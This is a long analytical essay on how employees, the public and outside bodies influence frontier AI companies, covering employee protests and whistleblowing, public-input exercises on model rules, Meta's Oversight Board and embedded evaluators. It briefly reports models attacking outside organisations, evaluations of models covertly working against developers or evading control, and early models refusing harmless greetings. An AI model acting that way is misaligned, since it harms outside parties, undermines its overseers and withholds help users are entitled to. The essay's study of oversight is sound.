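In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. On June 1 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that breaks international norms.

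The signatories won even though they were less than 5% of the roughly 85,000 people at Google's parent company, Alphabet. It helped that their demand would cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, less than a hundredth of one percent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue, although Google's managers had hoped the work would grow. The value of the staff's own shares barely depended on the contract either.

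The protest did not stop Project Maven, because other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 management removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from the principles Google had adopted after the Maven protest, which it could do without staff approval. Demis Hassabis, who had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google, co-wrote the explanation, which cited global competition for leadership in AI.

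In July 2026, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the breach, staff from several frontier AI companies issued a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down automated AI research, and point out that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Unlike the signatories of the Maven letter, they do not ask their employers to stop anything.

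This probably explains why executives could sign it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both did. Both companies endorsed the statement, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), while Mark Zuckerberg argued the same day that talk of AI doom and centralised regulation was the greater danger. Meta's chief scientist still signed, as did Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, who helps decide whether Meta releases a model. The statement was hardly a protest at OpenAI and Anthropic, but at Meta signing it put senior staff in open disagreement with a founder who can overrule them.

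### Promises not to criticise

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take back former employees' vested shares. Vox then published company documents with these terms and his signature. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their vested shares. It also released them from their promise not to disparage the company, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them.

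OpenAI quickly reversed the policy because it was very hard to defend in public and reversing it did not delay any product. The change still mattered for safety decisions, because former employees are often the only people who both know how a company made a decision and can risk describing it.

Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter the following month, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers of AI break no law. They asked companies to accept four principles:

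1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding their shares.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

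OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, which covers part of the second request. The fourth request is much harder for any company to accept, because it would let employees decide for themselves when the other routes had failed. No leading AI company is known to have adopted it in full.

### Three dismissals in 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which again raised the question of how much outside discussion it tolerates. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that helped investigate the breach. He says OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

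Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They write that Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor, that senior leaders knew of this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They also write that Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and that IT staff failed to remove that access when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and, by their account, reported it within minutes.

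OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Twenty House Democrats then wrote to Altman demanding an explanation. According to Constantin, their letter refers to reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

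Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a rule while sincerely trying to make the investigation work. Many security professionals routinely use disappearing messages, though they look bad. OpenAI has not published the details that would settle the question.

The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend much on who is right. If, as the three argue, conduct that was normal in September became a reason for dismissal in October, other employees have to guess what is allowed, and the cautious choice is to stop talking to outsiders. A company needs psychological safety most when it is investigating its own failures, so this was a bad time to leave the rules unclear. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to shut out external assessors, but that has not happened so far, and assessors began working inside the company in November.

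### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects AI company employees who report dangers, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Larch's biological weapons evaluator would qualify, but an engineer who trains models and notices the same fault probably would not. The law also excludes contractors. Staff outside the definition can still use California's general whistleblower law if they report a breach of the law.

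A covered employee can report that a developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that does one of the following:

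- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. The quarterly rule may be the most useful, because executives could dismiss the two warnings about monitoring at OpenAI without the board hearing of them. A qualifying report through the anonymous channel should reach the directors within about three months, though the law does not require anyone to act on it.

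The table compares SB 53 with two other laws that could protect staff.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees with safety duties at frontier developers | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or covered colleagues who can investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public |
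| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud against shareholders | Supervisors, federal agencies or Congress |

European law covers more people and more ways of reporting, but most frontier developers do their main work in the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London, where a 1998 British law protects workers who disclose dangers to health or safety. A broader AI Whistleblower Protection Act was introduced in Congress in May 2025 but does not appear to have passed. Anthropic's staff gained whistleblower protection under Sarbanes-Oxley when the company listed its shares. This could help an employee who believes that Anthropic has misled investors about a model's risks, but not one who thinks the company has accurately described a plan that is dangerous.

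None of these laws clearly protects a researcher who takes a concern to METR or to a friend at another safety organisation. SB 53 does not list independent evaluators as recipients of such concerns, even though AI companies increasingly rely on them. The fired researchers may not need this protection, since they deny sharing confidential information, but a colleague who wanted to show METR a suppressed test result would need it.

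No leading developer is known to publish a count of the concerns its staff raise, so people outside the companies don't know how often this happens or what happens next. A partial count may come in 2027, when California's attorney general must start publishing anonymised totals of reports from covered employees, but it will exclude concerns raised only within a company.

### Resignations

An employee who thinks speaking up has failed can leave. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that he had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company then dissolved the team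 and moved its work into other groups.

Leike joined Anthropic. That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 16 people at OpenAI were working on the long-term safety of AGI, down from about 30. If his estimate is right, the resignations made it easier for the remaining managers to go ahead without an argument.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought their safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making this decision alone.

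*Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) points out that Coxon left two months before any of his shares vested. Anthropic listed its shares ten weeks after he left, so he made a real financial sacrifice. That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, but it is weaker evidence that he is right. The best-known reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

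David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and thought AI companies needed the rigour of nuclear plants. He argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures.

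Robinson's criticism is more useful than most because he saw the evidence for each launch and objects to the method, regardless of what any single report said. He also said that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Few of his colleagues can therefore have been there when the board dismissed Altman, or can compare today's safety process with the one before ChatGPT.

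### The argument over leaving

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, thinks more staff who prioritize safety should leave frontier AI companies. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026), an appeal to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He does not expect adequate regulation in time, and he rejects each company's belief that it must win because only it would use the technology morally.

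Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and says that it needs people like his readers. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. His interest in recruiting doesn't make his argument wrong, but an engineer who accepts the argument would still have to judge whether a much smaller organisation can influence what the leading companies do.

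Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues against the view that careful people and companies should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). He agrees that a global pause would be best. If nobody can get one, he thinks the companies that take alignment seriously should stay ahead, then use their lead for safety research at the last possible moment.

If two such companies were six months ahead of everyone else, they could pause together for almost six months and use their most advanced models to work out how to control the next ones. They would need strong safety teams to do this, but Bengio wants people to leave these companies.

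The fallback depends on executives actually stopping. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, which is not encouraging, but OpenAI's training pause in August shows that a company can stop for at least two weeks. Benton (2026) notes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that companies that agreed to hold back together would currently risk antitrust liability. Alexander's plan also gives every company that considers itself careful a reason to hurry, because it needs the careful companies to be in front.

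Benton's choice falls between the two positions. He left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, hoping to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. He writes that his former colleagues feel less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. This worry seems most reasonable for safety staff, because an evaluator who leaves might have objected to a release, whereas losing a pretraining researcher such as Coxon just slows the company somewhat. Bengio's appeal is to people who put safety first, many of whom are evaluators.

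People who stay can still speak publicly, as Hubinger did, though often with some care. When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, he published his thoughts on safety-minded people working at such companies in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He says in the post that he is speaking only for himself, and that he showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

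### When pressure works

Staff have clearly changed company policy when the dispute was public and the company had little to lose by giving way, as with Maven and the non-disparagement agreements. There is no equally clear case of staff pressure making a company delay or withhold a frontier model. OpenAI suspended the release of GPT-6.1 in September 2026, while its employees were criticising it. But by then its models had attacked several outside organisations, which was reason enough for caution without pressure from staff.

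Releases are harder for staff to influence because they are the company's main business and every shareholder has a stake in them. Employees' loyalty to their leaders can also work against safety oversight. OpenAI's staff revolt in November 2023 showed how effective employees can be when their financial interests and loyalty align. Anthropic's Class E shares now give its employees a formal vote on a few matters, so a similar revolt there would have some legal force.

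A stock market listing may make former employees less dependent on the company. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so even people who have left have a reason to stay on good terms with it. After a listing, once any initial ban on selling ends, former employees can sell their vested shares to anyone and say what they like about the company. Current employees would still lose their unvested shares if they were fired, and would see the market's reaction to a delayed model the same day.

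## Public input into the rules for AI models

Unlike employees, members of the public usually take part in an AI company's decisions only when the company invites them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all invited public input since 2023. They have mostly asked how a model should behave, for example whether a chatbot should write political speeches, and have kept decisions about training and release for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described one exercise in enough detail for readers to follow it from the first question to the final rule.

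### A constitution written by vote

In 2023 Anthropic trained its Claude models on a "constitution", a list of 58 principles written by its staff, partly from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It then worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation focused on public participation in technology, to find out what would change if the public wrote the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

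The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in an unscreened pilot had submitted confused statements. They doubted this would bias the sample much, but AI also affects people who are unfamiliar with it, and about four in ten Americans had not heard of ChatGPT that March.

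Participants used Polis, an open-source website for gathering opinions from large groups. They voted to agree, disagree or pass on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense and anything it considered outside the scope of a constitution, which left 275 statements. One rejected statement would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. This may have been a bad idea, but it concerned who should have access to a model, which the exercise did not cover.

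Polis groups people by how they vote. It places each participant on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and then divides the map into clusters. This time it found two groups. The researchers scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that would agree with it and multiplying the two shares:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

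Suppose group A contains 80% of the participants and group B the other 20%. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is the product of the two rates, 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. A second statement has the support of 95% of group A but only 50% of group B. Its overall support is also 86%, so an ordinary vote would treat the two statements as equally popular, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would enter the constitution.

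This scoring stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also leaves out most disputed statements. Some participants wanted an AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights and others wanted the reverse, so neither statement made the list. Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how little the participants disagreed. However, people easily agree with very general statements, such as the final list's instruction to choose the response that "has the most good qualities".

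The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight than Anthropic did on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

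Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the public's principles alongside Anthropic's own. About a fifth of Anthropic's principles concern AI that threatens humanity, seeks power or puts its own interests first. Only a few of the public's do, such as one that favours the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". Part of the gap exists because the researchers merged repeated ideas in the public's list, while Anthropic's list contains many repetitions. Most participants may also have been thinking about an everyday chatbot, in which case a company that wanted their views on catastrophic risks would have to ask about those risks directly.

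### What the public's model did differently

To train a model on a constitution, Anthropic has an AI grader compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one that better fits a principle. It then trains the new model on many of these choices. The researchers trained two small models this way, with the same data and settings, differing only in the constitution. The table gives their main scores. The last two rows are Elo ratings, a system also used to rank chess players, and are based on people's comparisons of the models' answers.

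| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The only notable gap between the models is in harmlessness, where the model with Anthropic's constitution leads by 22 Elo points. This means people would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons, a difference that Huang and colleagues describe as only just statistically significant. Anthropic's first report on the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, found no significant difference.

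The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a social bias test, including disability. It also answered some questions that the other model avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion surveys, the public's model declined to answer more often, which fits the public's wish for impartiality.

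These differences are small, and none of the tests measured whether either model followed its constitution. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts, some of which had little to do with the public's principles. Anthropic called this "likely a mistake". Early versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" by apologising for harmful responses they had never given. The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. Participants had no say in that adjustment, although it may have affected users more than many of the principles did.

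The model trained on the public's principles remained a research project. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### OpenAI asks about examples

OpenAI's equivalent of Claude's constitution is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February 2025. It published its main study that August.

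OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to cover a range of opinions, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o.

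OpenAI asked participants to rank specific answers. This avoids one weakness of Anthropic's exercise, because a person who supports "balance" in general still has to decide whether a particular answer is balanced. But OpenAI chose every prompt, whereas Anthropic's participants could raise their own subjects. OpenAI's participants also did not read the Model Spec. The company had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec, and then compared the model's rankings with the participants' rankings.

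People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, but random guessing would score 50% if OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, as its list of limitations suggests. GPT-5 Thinking had also learned from data on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people partly for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the model's reading of the rules. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

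OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. A reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they increased agreement with the participants, and a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals but did not ask the participants whether the final wording reflected what they had meant.

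The table shows the best-known results, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, sets out.

| What participants supported | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, on any political subject | Adopted | It made an existing permission clearer |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused | It could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
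| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and safeguards |

The first two decisions appear in the October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. A user can ask for a speech in favour of a candidate. But if a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about his vote, it should offer general arguments rather than ones tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the target. This version also lets the model write a paragraph condemning "conversion therapy". That change may also have come from the study, since participants had disagreed with the Spec about pseudoscience.

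The decision on erotica came quickly. Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* that Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would soon be able to generate it, although the Spec from later that month still prohibited it in most contexts. The study probably had little influence on the decision, since users had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the first Spec came out in May 2024, and OpenAI was already exploring one.

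In all three cases, participants wanted the model to do more than the rules clearly allowed. This counts against the expectation that the public will make AI companies more cautious. OpenAI was probably right to refuse tailored political content, because participants judged one answer at a time and had no reason to consider the effect of a campaign sending out a million tailored letters. The company makes this point itself. But by the same reasoning, it can set aside any public preference it thinks people have not considered carefully enough, and nobody outside the company can overrule it.

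### Grants and public forums

OpenAI had earlier paid outsiders to design ways of consulting the public. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI", and nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. It told applicants that the results would not bind its decisions for the time being.

In a related pilot in June 2023, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to rank the risks of AI, a more direct question about its dangers than those in the later survey. Andresen (2023) wrote in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* that the ranking would inform "model evaluations and release criteria". OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December, but it is not known to have based any release threshold on the public's ranking.

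Meta has run public forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. A forum on chatbots in October 2023 involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Another forum, on AI agents, a year later involved about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

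Meta's participants discussed the issues with each other, which is an advantage over the other exercises. Anthropic's participants voted on one another's statements without talking to each other, and Huang and colleagues thought discussion could produce more considered views. However, Meta chose the subjects and kept the right to ignore the results.

### Who writes the rules in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the values it wants Claude to have. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, wrote most of it, with significant parts by Joe Carlsmith and contributions from several colleagues. Anthropic asked outsiders from different fields and traditions for comments but held no public vote, so the public had less influence over this constitution than over the experimental one in 2023.

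Anthropic has since consulted more widely. By May 2026 it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). It planned to meet legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next.

At least one of these meetings led to an experiment. Scholars of character formation had talked about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool for getting a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. In several internal tests, Claude misbehaved much less often with the tool built into its decision process, although Anthropic does not yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The scholars contributed an idea that engineers might have missed, without making any of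 the decisions themselves.

Anthropic has also asked far more people for their opinions. *Inviting hard questions* (July 2026) mentions a survey of 52,000 Americans, another of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, and dozens of focus groups. The company invited the public to send in difficult questions, giving "Who decides the rules for AI?" as one example, and promised to report on what it does about them, including where it falls short.

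OpenAI's staff still decide what goes into its Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from departments such as research, product, safety and legal approves the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company says that many changes have come from public feedback and that it is investing in collective alignment, but it does not appear to have repeated the August 2025 study.

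### Where the exercises fall on the ladder

Sherry Arnstein regarded attitude surveys as a typical form of consultation, the fourth rung of her ladder of citizen participation. Most efforts to gather public input on the rules for AI models also belong on that rung, however many people they involve.

| Exercise | Participants | Who decided the final rules | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 | Participants' votes, within limits the researchers set | Partnership for the research model, consultation for Claude |
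| OpenAI's ranking of AI risks, 2023 | Members of the US public | OpenAI | Consultation |
| Meta's forums, 2023 and 2024 | About 2,400 | Meta | Consultation |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | About 1,000 | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Consultation |
| Anthropic's dialogues, 2026 | People from more than 15 groups | Anthropic | Consultation |
| Anthropic's surveys, 2026 | About 133,000 | Anthropic | Consultation |

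The smaller of Anthropic's efforts gave people the most power. In 2023, about 1,000 participants decided most of what went into a constitution, and Anthropic trained a model on it without first deciding whether it liked the document. The company could do this because it had no plans to sell the model.

Projects outside the large companies have a similar record. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects. The vast majority consulted particular communities about narrow details and gave them no real power to decide. The essay does not explain how the reviewers chose the projects or exactly how many went further, so the finding is only a rough guide. According to the essay, participation also tends to end at launch, when control returns to whoever built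 or paid for the system.

Its author is helping to build an alternative in Malawi, a voice-based system for reporting crises. Community councils are meant to oversee how the system uses data, when its model changes and where it operates. This requires travel, translation and payments that cost more than a typical budget for developing such a system. Cost is a much weaker reason to forgo such oversight for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power.

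### The charge of window dressing

Anthropic trained a research model on the public's constitution, but no public consultation is known to have changed a leading AI company's decision to train, delay or release a commercial model. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content is the closest any consultation has come to a safety decision, and many participants opposed this restriction. Critics can reasonably ask whether these exercises are meant to make decisions look shared when they are not.

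The companies have a partial answer, since both published material that a company seeking only good publicity would have had little reason to release. OpenAI says that its study was an early experiment and that people who rank individual answers cannot weigh every risk. It admits that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy, and it published the participants' responses and the proposals it had turned down. Anthropic published its data and a long list of its own doubtful choices.

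Huang and colleagues wrote that their method did not cover public input into companies' governance decisions. They worried that it might distract from work on such input, or that people might think it was already suitable for those decisions. They also declined to present their participants' views as the will of the American public.

The two studies therefore look like honest research, but some of the companies' later descriptions are harder to defend. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that mechanisms such as collective alignment "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". Its one published collective alignment study involved about 1,000 people, most of whom probably did not know what the Model Spec said. The best-documented change it produced was a clearer version of an existing rule.

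A better test is whether a company has ever accepted a public decision it disliked. Neither Anthropic's disability principle nor OpenAI's rule on political speeches passes, since the companies gave up almost nothing by making those changes. Anthropic's promise to report what it does about the public's questions could produce a stronger example, but the company did not commit to changing any particular decision in response. Larch could make such a commitment by asking a panel how long outside experts should have to test its next model, and agreeing before the panel meets to wait that long.

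## Outside bodies with access or powers

Outside experts can use a waiting period well only if Larch shows them the information they need and cannot suppress their findings. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, but it depends on Meta for much of its information. The embedded assessors who joined OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 work inside the companies and publish findings, but they cannot overrule anyone.

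### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Mark Zuckerberg proposed the Oversight Board in 2018, when critics were complaining that one company decided what billions of people could say online. The board began taking cases in October 2020. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to review a decision about a post, and Meta can refer cases too. The board chooses which cases to hear, and a panel of five members decides each one.

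Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back. It put in $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Because trustees manage the money, Meta can't respond to an unwelcome ruling by withholding salaries. But Meta chose the first trustees, and when the money runs out, nobody else is likely to provide more.

Facebook (now Meta) picked the board's four original co-chairs and chose the other founding members with them. The board now selects its own new members, and the trustees formally appoint them for up to three terms of three years. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling.

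Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations within 60 days but can refuse them. In June 2023, for example, the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

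The board hears very few cases. In its first 14 months or so, it received more than a million appeals and issued 20 decisions, 14 of which overturned Meta's. By December 2025 it had decided roughly 200 cases and made more than 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta had carried out or was making progress on about three-quarters of them. That is a respectable share, but the count weights all recommendations equally, whether they concern a minor change to a help page or the suspension of a head of government.

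Meta also controls much of the information the board needs. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal used leaked documents to reveal the scale of "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users' posts special treatment. Despite its binding powers, the board had learned about this important part of the system from a newspaper, and it complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about it.

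### January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and let users add notes to misleading posts instead. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, including on immigration and gender, and cut back automated searches for less serious violations. Meta did not need the Oversight Board's approval for any of these changes, which probably affected more posts than all of the board's rulings combined.

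In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and for not saying whether it had checked their effects on human rights. It also made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess those effects. Meta kept its new policy. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so other shareholders could not have reversed it either.

Meta's Oversight Board has some influence over AI through its rulings on users' posts. In February 2024 it ruled on a misleadingly edited video of President Biden and called Meta's policy on manipulated media "incoherent", partly because it covered only videos made with AI. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated content. But the board has no part in training or releasing Meta's models. If Larch copied the arrangement, its board could order the company to delete a harmful chatbot answer, but executives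 alone would decide whether to release the chatbot.

### From testing models to working inside the company

AI companies let outsiders test their models for years before embedding any outsiders in-house, but they controlled what the testers could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out terms under which testers signed non-disclosure agreements and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications. Its sample contracts counted even a tester's own findings about an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

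Testers also had limited access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that these limits can make evaluations less rigorous. They add that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

Better tests of a finished model would still miss some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't check those by sending questions to a chatbot.

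In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, published on September 12, 2026, Nolan (2026) reported on an essay in which Dario Amodei promised evaluators permanent access. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies have linked their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

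### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16 OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme, with four organisations. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), with details from the assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
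| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI may have missed | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks, with selected tests and a handful of models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

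Goodfire is more like a supplier than an inspector, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI's managers than the other three.

Each assessor agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, and has provisionally agreed with OpenAI to assess the company's monitoring as well. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can ask for more access as they go and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

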